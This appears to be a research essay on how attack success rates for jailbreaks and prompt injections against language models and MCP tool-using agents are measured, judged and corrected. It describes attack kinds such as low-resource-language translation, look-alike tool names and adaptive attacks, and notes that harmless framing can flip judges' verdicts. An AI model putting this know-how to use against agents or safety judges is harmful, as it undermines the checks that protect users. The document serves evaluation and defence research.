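Nguyen and colleagues measured attack success rates with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success. The second was a trained classifier, and the third was a language model, Qwen3-30B, which scored how specific and convincing each answer was. An attack that translates requests into languages with little training data had success rates of 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7% under the three judges, respectively. It ranked first of eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third. Of 50 final answers from Vicuna, 31 only translated the request back into English.

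No judge was always the strictest. The classifier found no successes for the fictional attack, while Qwen3 put its ASR at 37.3%.

The effect of a judge's errors is easy to calculate for a single try. Let α be the true success rate, and let TPR and FPR be the judge's recall and false-positive rate in recognising successes. On average,

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two models with the same true rate, α = 0.5, and a judge that is right about 80% of each model's answers. The measured ASRs are nevertheless 0.46 and 0.60. This happens if TPR and FPR are 0.76 and 0.16 for one model but 0.90 and 0.30 for the other. Researchers who know both error rates can recover the true rate:

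α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

which gives 0.5 for both models. Using the same judge for every model is therefore not enough, and neither is showing that its overall accuracy is equal.

False positives inflate the attack success rate more as the number of tries grows. If a model never complies but the judge has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each answer, the measured rate after 100 tries is about 63%.

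Real judges make large errors. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared judges with human majority votes on 596 answers. A specialised classifier found 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful (its precision). Three language models used as judges had a precision of 81% to 94%, but found 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. Adding harmless framing around an unchanged harmful answer reversed the language models' verdicts 57% to 100% of the time, so a model could look safer just because of its style.

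*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more pessimistic about automatic judges. It collected 6,642 human labels for answers to several attacks and found the judges only slightly better than chance on a sample balanced between harmful and harmless answers. In one comparison, an attack that samples many answers to slightly varied prompts had the highest attack success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterwards. But people labelled only answers that one automatic judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals. Those are easy to judge, so the result does not show that judges are near chance on all answers.

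That study corrects ASR by multiplying it by the judge's precision, and Gao also recommends correcting for precision. This removes false positives but cannot restore successes that the judge missed. For a judge that finds only 6% of harmful answers, the misses are the larger problem. Using several judges doesn't reliably correct judging errors either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong.

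### Two ways to score the same attacks

Some attacks on AI agents leave evidence that a program can check. In *COPEX*, Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues (2026) used the same surrounding software to test nine models as agents that use tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to tools and data. For six attacks on four of the models, they compared fixed checks of the record of each run, such as whether the agent called a forbidden tool, with a language model's verdicts.

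The average attack success rate (ASR) was 76.7% with the fixed checks and 83.3% with the language model. The difference was 3.3 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 but 13.3 for Grok 4.3, so which of the two was more vulnerable depended on the method. With 30 trials per model, this reversal depends on a few verdicts. The methods differed more clearly on an attack that uses a look-alike tool name, where the ASR was 60% for all four models with the fixed checks and 100% with the language model. The checks recorded only whether the agent had called the tool, while the language model's verdicts also depended on whether the agent had trusted its output.

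Birhan and colleagues then had a second language model score 1,892 saved trials from the main benchmark. These are the results for five of the nine models:

| Model under attack | ASR judged by Claude Haiku 4.5 | ASR judged by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 34.0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 64.9% | 49.8% |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 74.1% | 50.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 84.0% | 80.3% |

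The two judges ranked the nine models similarly (ρ = 0.93, calculated from the published values), so a new score would have about the same rank correlation with either. The sizes of the differences between models are much less certain. Llama's ASR was 43 percentage points above Opus's according to one judge and 15 according to the other. The Claude judge counted fewer successful attacks than GPT-5.5 did only for the two Claude models. This could be a bias towards related models, or the Claude models may fail in ways that the two judges treat differently.

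### Do fixed attacks predict adaptive ones?

Many tests of defences reuse a fixed list of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and put considerable resources into the search. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but the adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

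*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a smaller but still large gap for prompt injections. On Qwen3-4B, the highest ASR that any attack achieved against each defence averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. Some defences with a low ASR under fixed attacks reached 50% under adaptive ones. The adaptive tests used 40 cases selected for being vulnerable, which may exaggerate the gap.

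These results show that fixed attacks give ASRs that are far too low, but not whether fixed attacks still rank defences correctly. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences, so their figures can't be used to compare rankings.

The COPEX results offer a partial test because they group 25 attacks by where they enter the system: the user's task, the client software, the server and its tools, or the network connection. The rank correlation between two of these groups ranges from 0.21 to 0.69, calculated from the published averages for the nine models. GPT-4.1, for example, had the fourth-lowest attack success rate for attacks through the task but the third-highest for attacks through the client. A score that predicts resistance to one group may therefore predict resistance to another poorly.

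The network group has the lowest correlations and contains only three attacks. One of them succeeded every time against every model because it redirects traffic where the model cannot detect it. Such attacks test the security of the system around the model and should not count towards the model's own robustness.

### Too weak to be fooled

A model can also resist an attack because it is unable to do what the attacker wants. One COPEX attack is designed to make the agent call an unnecessary tool before its main task. It succeeded 40% to 80% of the time against the seven larger models but never against Llama-3.2 3B or Qwen-2.5 3B. Both small models did worse than average on many other attacks. They may have failed to follow the steps rather than recognized the attack, but Birhan and colleagues did not test this. They also instructed the language-model judge to record an attack as "detected"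 when the evidence was unclear, so a confused model could be credited with detecting it.

A capability baseline would measure how often each model can complete harmless tasks with the same steps as the harmful ones. Suppose Model A can complete 20% of the harmless tasks and the attack succeeds in 10% of cases, while Model B can complete all of them and the attack succeeds in 30%. Model A looks more robust by attack success rate (ASR). But if the attack succeeds only where the model can do the steps, it succeeds in 50% of the cases Model A is capable of completing, compared with 30% for Model B.

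The harmless tasks also expose a model that refuses everything. Such a model would have an ASR of 0 but be as useless as the detector that flags every file.

### What a sound check would include

The first step is to settle the requests, the rule for success and the attacker's access before testing any model. The requests need checking by hand. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities from Chu and colleagues' study and found only one where an answer would clearly break the relevant policy.

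People should then label a random sample of answers for each model and attack, including answers that the judge did not flag. Suppose the judge flags 300 of 1,000 single-try answers. People label 100 of the flagged answers and find 80 harmful, then label 100 of the others and find 5 harmful. The corrected ASR is

0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275

with a margin of about 4 percentage points from the labelling. Correcting for precision alone would give 0.24. With several tries per request, a request should count as a success only after a person has confirmed at least one harmful answer, and the sample should include requests for which the judge flagged nothing.

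Every model should face the same limit on tries. Authors should report ASR at several limits, such as 1, 10 and 100, along with the ASR from repeating the plain request the same number of times. Nguyen and colleagues point out that attacks can use different amounts of compute even when they get the same number of answers, because some also run other models or calculate gradients. Authors should therefore report each attack's compute next to its ASR.

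The number of requests also affects how precise the result is. With 50 requests, an ASR of 50% has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Maloyan calculates that two independent tests of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 28 points or more.

If the new score has adjustable settings, its developers should choose them using some families of attack and test the score on others. Splitting the prompts at random is not enough, because variants of one attack would end up on both sides of the split. At least one held-out family should adapt to each model and its defences. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) follows a similar rule by using attackers who know the defence they face, and it names the one defence for which its budget did not allow this.

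Finally, authors should check whether the new score predicts the corrected ASR on the held-out attacks better than the capability baseline does. If it doesn't, the score may only be measuring how well the models follow instructions.
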